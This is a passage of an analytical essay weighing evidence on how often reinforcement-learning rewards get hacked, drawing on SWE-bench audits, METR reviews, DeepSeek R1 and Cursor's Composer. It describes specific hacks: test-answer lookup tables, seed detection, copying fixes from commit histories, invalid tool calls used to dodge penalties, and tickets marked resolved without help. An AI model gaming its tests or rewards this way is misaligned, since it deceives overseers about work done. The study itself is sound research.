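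R1-Zero's training penalised drift from a reference model only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.001. The team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured total drift from the starting model. Limited optimisation is therefore a poor explanation of why these rewards worked. A better explanation is that it is hard to get a boxed number right without solving the problem.

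No simple rule can check whether general advice is helpful, so for the final R1 model the team also used reward models. It built one from 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. The judge scored each pair four times with the order randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. Even so, the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives another reason for adding preference rewards late: they were feasible only once the model's reasoning was well established.

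This last stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while DeepSeek reports only marginal gains in mathematics and coding. The ArenaHard gain is weak evidence that R1 became more helpful, because a language model judges that benchmark and DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format to create its preference pairs. R1 may instead have become better at getting high scores from this kind of judge.

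DeepSeek's experience supports the optimistic view for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, the company found that it could use a reward model only sparingly. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up reinforcement learning is still an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Tests can check whether code runs correctly, but software projects have other requirements too. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has compared test results with human review in two studies. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken people 1.3 hours on average to resolve. The agent's code passed the hidden tests in 38 per cent of runs, with a wide margin of error.

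METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, one per issue, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Of the four that passed every test, one lacked part of the core function, all four had too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 26 minutes on average. They compared each solution with a human-written one but were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls the time estimates very rough.

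In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code.) The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch.

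The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The models' adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

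METR removed leftover debugging files and asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models were at a disadvantage in having one attempt and no feedback, since human developers usually revise their work after review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and notes that newer models might do better.

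Test-based graders can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this in its own sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

### Is a poor patch a hacked reward?

Some of the rejected patches fixed the bug but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These patches are evidence of a loose proxy rather than reward hacking, because they achieved the main aim and fell short on qualities the tests never measured. R1-Zero's reward similarly covered correct answers and the required format but not readable reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

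Other patches passed the tests without resolving the issue. The result is the same as if the model had cheated successfully, even if it made an honest attempt and the tests missed its mistake. METR's 2025 study looked for deliberate shortcuts and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent couldn't see the hidden tests, so it had little chance to tailor its code to them. Gaps in the tests explain most of the remaining faults better than cheating does.

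Further training on a loose proxy can keep improving the code, though more slowly than it improves the score, whereas continued hacking eventually makes the code worse. Across the five models in its 2026 study, METR found that maintainers' acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. This fits a loose proxy better than hacking, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and it shrank when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time. The models also differed in many ways besides their reinforcement learning.

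Whether the tests are adequate depends on what the designers will accept. For a developer who wants a useful first draft, 26 minutes of repairs on a job that would otherwise take 1.3 hours is a good result. A company that wants to merge code without human review would need a better proxy, since maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes the tests.

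## The reply that published environments are a selected sample

Opponents of the optimistic view point out that the rewards for Dota 2, Atari and R1-Zero are on record because somebody thought the results worth writing up. An environment usually becomes a benchmark, and a training run becomes a paper, only after its designers have seen the reward work. A survey of published work could therefore find few hacked rewards even if designers had run into many. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection.

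### Where rewards drop out

The selection starts before anyone writes a reward, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how problems were chosen for SWE-bench, the parent collection of SWE-bench Verified. Each problem comes from a resolved GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and has tests to go with it. A complaint about a confusing menu would rarely qualify, because it is hard to write a test for.

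Games come with scores that designers and players have already tuned. A studio wants its score to rise when people play well, and its testers and customers are likely to find the obvious loopholes before any researcher does. But they tune the score for human players, and most people who buy a racing game want to race. OpenAI had already put CoastRunners into an internal racing benchmark when its agent found a lagoon where it could keep scoring points without finishing the race.

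High scores can hide such failures, and researchers may have no reason to look for them. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter to them whether an agent succeeded through a loophole.

Some rewards are never published because teams abandon them. A team whose robot keeps exploiting its reward may switch to another task, program the behaviour by hand or give up. Nobody records these rewards, so the size of this filter is unknown, but it could be larger than the other filters.

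Even when a project is published, its early failures may be left out or appear only in an appendix. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, reports one such failure in an appendix. The researchers used the first version of their grader as a training reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging it and led it to pass wrong answers. They then added a style check, which stopped the exploit. A survey of released benchmarks would count this grader as a success, although the agent hacked its first version.

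### What the filters can do to a rate

Suppose designers write 100 rewards and agents hack 40 of them. The designers drop 36 of the hacked rewards (90 per cent) and publish the other 4 along with the 60 adequate ones. The failure rate among published rewards is then 4 / 64, or about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among first drafts.

In general, if p is the first-draft rate and d is the share of hacked rewards that designers drop, the published rate is

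h = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The formula also gives the first-draft rate implied by a published rate. If 10 per cent of published rewards are hacked, the first-draft rate is 10 per cent when designers drop none of the failures, 18 per cent when they drop half, and 53 per cent when they drop nine in ten. A published rate is therefore little help in estimating the first-draft rate without some idea of d.

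The example assumes that every adequate reward gets published, but projects also end because the money runs out or the agent never learns. If half of the adequate rewards also went unpublished, the published record would contain 30 adequate rewards and 4 hacked ones, a hacking rate of 12 per cent. The distortion depends on how much more often hacked rewards go unpublished than adequate ones do.

The value of d also differs between the successes described so far. Toromanoff and colleagues trained the same algorithms on 61 Atari games and reported the poor results along with the rest, so d was probably low at that stage, though the games' scores had already been tuned for years. OpenAI Five is more exposed to the objection. If its hand-weighted reward had produced a team that collected gold and never won, the project might well have ended without a paper.

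### The opposite bias

Reward hacking makes a good story, so the published record is also biased in the opposite direction, toward failures. People have spent a decade retelling a blog post about a boat in a racing game that caught fire while circling a lagoon, but nobody writes a post about an agent that completes the race as intended.

The best-known collection of such stories is a public spreadsheet kept by Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the DeepMind article on specification gaming. In her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she describes merging several existing lists and invites readers to submit missing cases through a form. She requires each case to be clearly a hack rather than just a suboptimal solution. The list covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, and later entries include language models that cheated in tests rather than in training.

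The spreadsheet had 30 entries when it first appeared in April 2018, around 60 in April 2020, and about 70 in a later public copy. It doesn't record rewards that worked. Krakovna and colleagues introduce the 60 examples by saying that these behaviours are common, but 60 cases can't establish that. Sixty hacks would be a rate of 10 per cent if researchers had trained agents on 600 natural proxies by then, but 0.1 per cent if they had trained them on 60,000.

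The lists that feed such a collection have the same gap. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. The call was a good way to learn about failures that might otherwise have stayed within one laboratory, but it covered only surprises. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, but does not compare the 44 cases with the number of times agents did as they were told.

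These catalogues can also undercount, since they include only hacks that someone recognised and reported. They show that hacking happens in many kinds of system and takes many forms, but neither they nor the published successes show how often it happens.

### Two ways a test can be wrong

An audit avoids part of the problem. Auditors look for faults in published environments, regardless of what people say about them. This can't show how many rewards were dropped before publication, but it does show how sound the published ones are. Most recent audits have covered software benchmarks, because their tests are easy to rerun and many training rewards work the same way.

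The headline figures from these audits combine two opposite errors. Some tests reject correct work, which makes a model look worse than it is. Others accept wrong work, and only these give a model something to exploit. If a shortcut also exists, rejecting correct work can strengthen the incentive to take it, because honest attempts then get no reward.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified is easy to misread because it covered a selected sample. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, such as a function name. In 18.8 per cent,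 they checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this audit as evidence that flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI reported that the tests rejected correct ones. The audit was very unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it sampled problems that a strong model kept failing, and a problem whose tests accept almost any patch would not be among them. The benchmark's original screening had a similar bias. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and keep 500, and the experts looked mainly for vague descriptions and tests that rejected valid fixes.

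OpenAI's second audit covered SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, which has 731 public problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of these are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems, which then went through two separate reviews, one by investigator agents under a researcher's supervision and one by a panel of engineers. The agents classed 200 as broken and the engineers classed 249. Low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, are the only one of OpenAI's four main categories in which wrong work is accepted. The agents put about 30 problems (4.1 per cent of the benchmark) in this category, and the engineers put about 69 (9.4 per cent) there.

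Other large figures also include faults that reject correct work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the problems are unsolvable. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks and reports critical issues in over 25.7 per cent of tasks, but this figure combines faults that reject correct work with faults that reward bad work. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, by nearly 10 per cent each. Models must have been doing worse on the faulty tasks, so the faults in these two benchmarks probably rejected correct work more often than they rewarded bad work.

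### How many graders accept wrong work

Counting exploitable graders requires trying to exploit them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports one such attempt on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The researchers told three leading models to find shortcuts that would pass the grader without solving the task. The models couldn't see the grader's code. A language model then judged whether each passing attempt was a hack or a real solution. By this measure, 409 tasks, or 22 per cent, were exploitable. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms.

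Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, relied less on a judge's opinion. He asked a model for patches that would pass a problem's tests without fixing the bug, ran them, and counted the problem as exploitable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. This comparison was needed because 31 per cent of the supposed exploits from an attacker that had not seen the reference fix were actually the correct solution. Rajan later attacked several newer benchmarks in a similar way, but required each hack to fail an added test that the reference fix passes.

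| Benchmark and attacker | Tasks | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 58% |
| The same, without sight of the reference fix | 49 | 32% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 112 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62 | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67 | 1% |

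The figures for SWE-bench Verified are probably too high as estimates of what a model could exploit in training. The attacker saw some of the tests, which a model in training normally doesn't, and in the first two rows it also saw part of the reference fix. A patch that differs from the reference may also be a valid alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the figures fell from 22 to 8 per cent and from 58 to 22 per cent. The sample is small and comes from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

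The result for SWE-bench Pro V2 is more surprising because, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers had spent 404 hours reviewing the original problems before this release. Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 problems, over twice the share that OpenAI's engineers had marked as having low-coverage tests in the unrepaired version. One of his successful patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained only a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. A reviewer could consider those 16 queries a fair selection without noticing that such a table would pass. However, the attack included a round in which the model could read the tests, so some of these exploits would be hard to find without that access.

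Wang and colleagues looked for faults that affect a whole benchmark at once. Their automated auditor, BenchJack, could study the evaluation code of ten popular benchmarks before writing an exploit. On nine of them it achieved nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. One flaw in the set-up, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment, made nearly every task exploitable, whether or not its own tests were weak. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how carefully people write individual tests. A laboratory that trained on the same tasks in a better-isolated system would avoid many of these exploits.

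Some loopholes take no skill to exploit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks that an agent can pass by returning nothing.

### From exploitable to exploited

All of these attackers had been told to look for exploits. A model trying to fix a bug may never come across the table of 16 answers. Measuring how often wrong work earns a reward in ordinary use requires examining attempts by models that nobody asked to cheat.

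Rajan did this for three public collections of training data, each made up of attempts that had passed their tests. In the first, SWE-smith, he ran 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix. Of these, 61 per cent behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19 per cent did so on a case that the bug report describes. After a review by a language model, he classed 6.9 per cent as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. The figure was 5.4 per cent in the second collection and 2.3 per cent in the third.

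Some of these patches look like deliberate tricks. One detected the tests' random seeds and returned prepared answers. Others were partial fixes that the tests failed to catch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two weaknesses that allow this. The tests may never run the affected code, or they may check its behaviour only superficially. The rates would also be different after long training against the same tests, because training reinforces any trick that works.

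Estimates of how often passing patches are wrong can differ greatly, even on the same benchmark. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. For each attempt, the audit generates new tests for requirements the patch may have missed and keeps those that the reference solution passes. Rajan reports that this method refuted 34.4 per cent of the attempts overall and 43.5 per cent of those on DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks written from scratch. In his own audit of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches, he confirmed only 12 (0.9 per cent) as wrong.

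The two audits used different models and attempts, but most of the gap may come from how each defines a wrong patch. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40 per cent, gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, which is close to TestJack's figure. The audit then kept only the patches that two model reviewers agreed were wrong, which left 47. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan calls his count a lower bound, and no person labelled any of the cases. Counting every departure from the reference as an error would presumably give something like an upper bound, and the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

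Even when a benchmark's tests are sound, models may also be able to look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers this way. An audit that compares patches with the reference would pass all the copied fixes, because they are correct.

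These audits are evidence against the optimists, and also against the simple selection argument that publication removes nearly all exploitable rewards. A model that tries can exploit a fifth of published graders. Publication seems to remove the failures that designers happen to notice, and most designers of coding benchmarks were not trying to break their own tests. But in ordinary use, by the stricter count, models seldom exploited the remaining flaws.

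### Whether the selected sample is the relevant one

Defenders of the optimistic view can accept that published environments are a selected sample and still deny that this matters. People will keep choosing tasks that are easy to score, borrowing measures that others have tuned, and dropping rewards that work badly. Defenders can therefore judge the rewards people actually use by those that survive this selection, just as passengers judge the safety of air travel by the aircraft in service and not by abandoned prototypes. In the earlier example, the right population is then the 64 that survived, and the rate is 6 per cent.

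This is a good answer when future designers can be as selective as past ones. A research group demonstrating a learning algorithm can pick another game if the first one goes wrong, but a company that has promised its customers an assistant for medical or legal advice can't switch tasks. It starts with one of the 100 first drafts, and if that draft is hacked, it has to find another reward for the same task or do without one. DeepSeek was in this position with general advice, where it had no rule-based alternative and used its reward models sparingly.

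The answer also depends on designers noticing the failures they are supposed to drop. The 4 hacked rewards in the example may have been published because their hacks were harder to spot, not because they were milder than the 36 that were dropped.

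## The reply that developers repair rewards until they work

A company that can't switch tasks has to make its reward work, usually by rewriting it. Opponents of the optimistic view see this as a second reason to discount the record of successes. The reward in a finished system may be the tenth version, after nine others failed. Its success would then reflect the designers' effort, not the safety of training on any reward written in good faith.

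A complete record of finished systems would correct for selective reporting, but it would still be little evidence of how well first-draft rewards work, because developers may have repaired the rewards along the way. This matters more for systems that needed more repair. OpenAI Five's designers reported only minor tweaks to their hand-weighted reward, but many other designers describe a longer process.

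### How designers arrive at a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The designers of the eight driving rewards described earlier had all used trial and error too.

Some researchers now have a language model do the rewriting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of such a method, Eureka, on a simulated task in which a robot presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy on each. The best policy succeeded in 89 per cent of its attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward for further revision. Anyone who saw only that reward would not know that another draft had failed completely. However, the failed policy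 may have learned nothing rather than hacked its reward.

Barber and Denain give the fullest account of this work for language models. Their interviewees ranked resistance to hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. One founder of an environment-building company said that checking for hacks takes "many many iterations". A few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000, ten times the top of the usual range. Interviewees also found it hard to maintain quality as they produced more tasks, because they had to check the work of more contractors. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites.

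This is testimony from interviewees, who didn't report how many drafts a typical task needs, how many of those drafts a model hacks, or how many tasks still have exploitable graders when training begins. Founders who sell environments also have a reason to stress how hard it is to build a good one, although researchers on the buying side agreed with them about hacking.

Barber and Denain add that models had become better at not reward hacking over the past year. They give no measurements, and the remark could support either side. Models less inclined to cheat would leave designers with less to repair, but if laboratories trained them not to cheat, the improvement is itself the result of repair.

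In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes reading thousands of records of agents' attempts over five years of such work, including reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. Her rule of thumb is to fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5 per cent of attempts to fail. That figure covers crashes and out-of-date data as well as exploitable rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often models hack their rewards.

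### First-draft and residual rates

Suppose again that designers write 100 rewards and agents hack 40 of them. This time the designers drop none and repair them instead. If each round of repair halves the number of hacked rewards, 20 remain after one round, 10 after two and 5 after three. The first-draft rate is 40 per cent and the residual rate is 5 per cent. In general, if p is the first-draft rate and each round fixes a share q of the hacked rewards, the residual rate after n rounds is

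p(1 − q)ⁿ.

Of the 95 adequate rewards in the finished collection, 60 worked from the start and 35 needed repair, so repair accounts for more than a third of the successes. The residual rate alone can't show this, because a rate of 5 per cent could come from a first-draft rate of 5 per cent with no repair, 10 per cent with one halving, or 40 per cent with three. Calculating the first-draft rate from the residual rate requires knowing how many rounds of repair there were and how much each one fixed, and designers rarely publish either.

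It may also be optimistic to assume that each round halves the number of hacked rewards. Designers probably fix the easy flaws first, and a new rule can create another loophole. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from further rounds of automated revision, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. If the first round fixed half of the 40 hacked rewards, the second a quarter of the remainder and the third an eighth of what was left, about 13 would still be hacked.

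### What people write when researchers are watching

Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

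Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average before submitting one.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. For 25 of the 30 rewards, this policy did the task as well as possible when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. When they were in opposite corners, it did so for only 14. So 16 of the rewards (53 per cent) failed to describe the task correctly in at least one layout.

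One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent gets 0.3 every step there, while on the way to the food it might become thirsty and get −1 per step. Most participants scored each condition by how good it seemed at that moment, without considering how the scores would add up over time.

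The 53 per cent failure rate already reflects revision, since participants had tried about four rewards each. But they had only an hour, and the test was strict because it was based on the best possible policy under each reward. An ordinary training run might never reach that policy, so some of the failed rewards might have been adequate in practice.

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) asked 12 graduate students to write rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet. The students had a short period to train policies, watch videos of the results and revise their rewards. The researchers then trained a standard algorithm on each final version. The average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters of runs, was 0.44 on a scale where random behaviour gives 0 and the benchmark's own carefully engineered reward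 gives 1.

Some of the weaker rewards contained much the same terms as the engineered one but weighted them differently. One gave a penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1, where the engineered reward used 7.5. Much of the benchmark's success therefore depended on tuning that a reader of its reward function wouldn't notice. A low score doesn't prove that the arm hacked its reward, because poor weights can also prevent learning. But two of the 12 rewards had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and the students didn't fix either error when they revised their work.

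The driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had been through a longer process, and their designers were satisfied with the results. Nine of the ten papers studied most closely gave enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. A hypothetical reward that gave 1 point per 100 metres and subtracted 20 for a crash would score crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip at 50 − 20 = 30 points and staying parked at 0.

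The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. None of the nine required safer driving than they estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which should not be held to road standards.)

Yet the same researchers saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in what the cars had learned. They suggest that designers would have noticed and removed any during trial and error. They did find a milder case, in which a car rewarded for staying near the centre of the track failed to take the best line through the track. A reward that scores crashing above staying parked may do little damage as long as the agent can earn even more by completing the trip. The flaw becomes serious when the car can't drive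 safely and should stay where it is. Trial and error had made the behaviour acceptable in the situations the designers tested, but it hadn't corrected the reward.

### One repair from flaw to fix

Composer is a coding model made by the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training it on the responses of people using it for their own work. Cursor converts those responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

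Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. A call in the wrong format is invalid and does nothing. The team originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those attempts. As a result, it began to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for example, that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and that Composer succeeds at a type of task 20 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average. An attempt with a broken call is discarded, so it has no effect on training, much like earning 0. Training makes honest attempts at this task less likely but does nothing to discourage broken calls, so they become a growing share of the model's behaviour. With these rewards, a broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of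 success is below half.

The team fixed the flaw by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative. In the simple example, a broken call now earns −1, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average.

A second flaw was harder to repair. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The team couldn't treat every question as a failure, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the modification or how they decided how much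 asking was right.

### Hacks that designers don't see

Both of Composer's hacks changed something the team could measure, either the number of broken calls or the rate of edits. Designers can't repair a hack that leaves no such trace. Suppose 30 of the 40 hacked rewards in the earlier example produce visibly bad behaviour and 10 do not. Three rounds of halving reduce the visible cases from 30 to about 4 but leave the other 10 unchanged. The true residual rate is then about 14 per cent, while the designers believe it is 4 per cent. More rounds would bring the true rate closer to 10 per cent but never below it.

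Repair can also turn a visible hack into a hidden one, because designers stop revising once the behaviour looks right. If all 40 hacks are visible at first but one repair in five only hides the problem, three rounds leave 5 visible hacks and 7 hidden ones, a residual rate of 12 per cent.

Developers can miss a hack because it occurs only in situations nobody tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers make sure a reward works in the situations they think of, but an agent will eventually meet others, such as a new type of terrain. Testing only the cases that look difficult doesn't solve this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for choosing driving situations that will help a designer improve a reward, and some of the most useful ones looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two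 other vehicles.

Designers may also miss a fault even when they watch the right situation. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for patient-care tasks. A video doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing. Before people checked the clips, an automatic judge had also scored some in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

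The researchers who examined the driving rewards suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than on the drafts. If so, an exploit that takes a long time to learn may first appear after the designers have stopped revising the reward.

### Repair as ordinary engineering

An optimist can accept almost all of this, since the optimistic view already includes testing and revision. Programmers expect the first version of a program to contain bugs, and people still rely on software because testing removes most of the serious ones. Similarly, a company deciding whether to use reinforcement learning wants to know how well the reward will work after testing and revision. For that company, the 35 repaired rewards are as good as the 60 that worked at once, and the share that work at first only affects the cost of development.

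That cost is lower than the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, or 8 to 83 per cent as much as the computing spent on it. The gap is larger for whole companies. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending about $1 billion on environments, while OpenAI's computing costs for research and development in 2026 are projected at about $19 billion. A bad task wastes the computing power spent on it, so laboratories have a commercial reason to pay for repairs.

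One repair can often fix many tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in early training runs, a coding model copied fixes from projects' version histories and took finished code from leftover build folders. The developers removed those histories, the build files and duplicate copies of the code, and protected the test files from changes. A team can apply rules like these to thousands of environments, including new ones, so the work per task should fall as the team identifies more exploits.

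Some repairs can also be automated. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on each student's reward alone and a second policy on the same reward plus a direct measure of whether the cabinet opened. Whenever the second policy did worse at opening the cabinet than the first, the algorithm gave that measure more weight. This raised the average from 0.44 to 0.94 without changing the students' rewards. The method requires a reliable measure of success, which many tasks lack, but it shows that training with a poorly written reward can still produce a good result.

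The optimist can also point to products that work. Cursor compared versions of Composer and found that the newly trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and that users sent it 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are also proxies, but they come from people trying to get their own work done. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with when serving such people than in a simulated environment, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They say each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" that helps the team improve its training.

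### Noticing in time and keeping pace

A bug report is useful only if it arrives before the bug does serious damage. Users of a coding assistant can put up with a few hours of unnecessary questions, but the first sign of a bug in a self-driving car might be a collision. A report may also never reach the people who maintain the reward. Auriel W gives the example of a customer-support agent rewarded for changing a ticket's status from open to resolved. The agent learns to mark tickets as resolved whether or not it has helped the customer. The company's figures then improve, and it will discover the problem only if customers complain again and somebody connects their complaints to the reward.

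Developers may also have to repair a reward again when they change the training set-up, because a reward tuned with one algorithm may work badly with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for their food-and-water task and ranked them by how well the resulting agents performed. When they repeated the test after changing how much weight the agent gave to later rewards, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of the differences may reflect how easily the agents learned rather than hacking, but they show that a revision's success can depend on the exact training set-up.

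More training can also make an earlier repair insufficient. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained on real software projects, some of which included later versions of the code that contained the answer. The developers removed the usual routes to those versions, but later in training the model found new ones, including downloading the project again from the internet. The developers couldn't cut off internet access because the model also needed it for legitimate work, so they blocked any command that combined a project's address with a download tool. After inspecting the model's attempts by hand, they concluded that the fix had effectively eliminated hacking. They don't report how many attempts they read, and they could have missed hacks they didn't recognise.

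Cursor similarly reports unexpected reward hacking as Composer 2.5 became more skilled. It trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2.

Suppose that 5 of 100 rewards are hacked when a new model arrives, that each new model starts to hack 10 more, and that each round of repairs halves the number hacked. If developers have time for three rounds before the next model, the number falls to about 2 and stays between 1 and 2 after each set of repairs. If they have time for only one round, it rises to 7 or 8 and gradually approaches 10. If the number of newly hacked rewards grew with each model, the same amount of repair would eventually leave more rewards hacked with every generation.

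## The reply that more capable models hack more

Whether developers can keep up with repairs depends on how many new exploits each new model finds. Opponents of the optimistic view expect that number to grow. They argue that many rewards worked only because the agents were too weak to find the flaws. For instance, the Atari agents that fell far short of human records may have missed exploits that stronger players would find. If the opponents are right, agents should hack a larger share of these rewards as they become more capable. Pan and colleagues tested this prediction on a small scale by varying the size of their networks.

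The argument is especially strong for language models. An agent in a racing game finds a loophole by steering into it, but a language model that can program can read a test file, work out what the test checks, and write code that passes and does nothing else. Any improvement in its programming makes it better at both this and the task itself.

### Frequency, sophistication and harm

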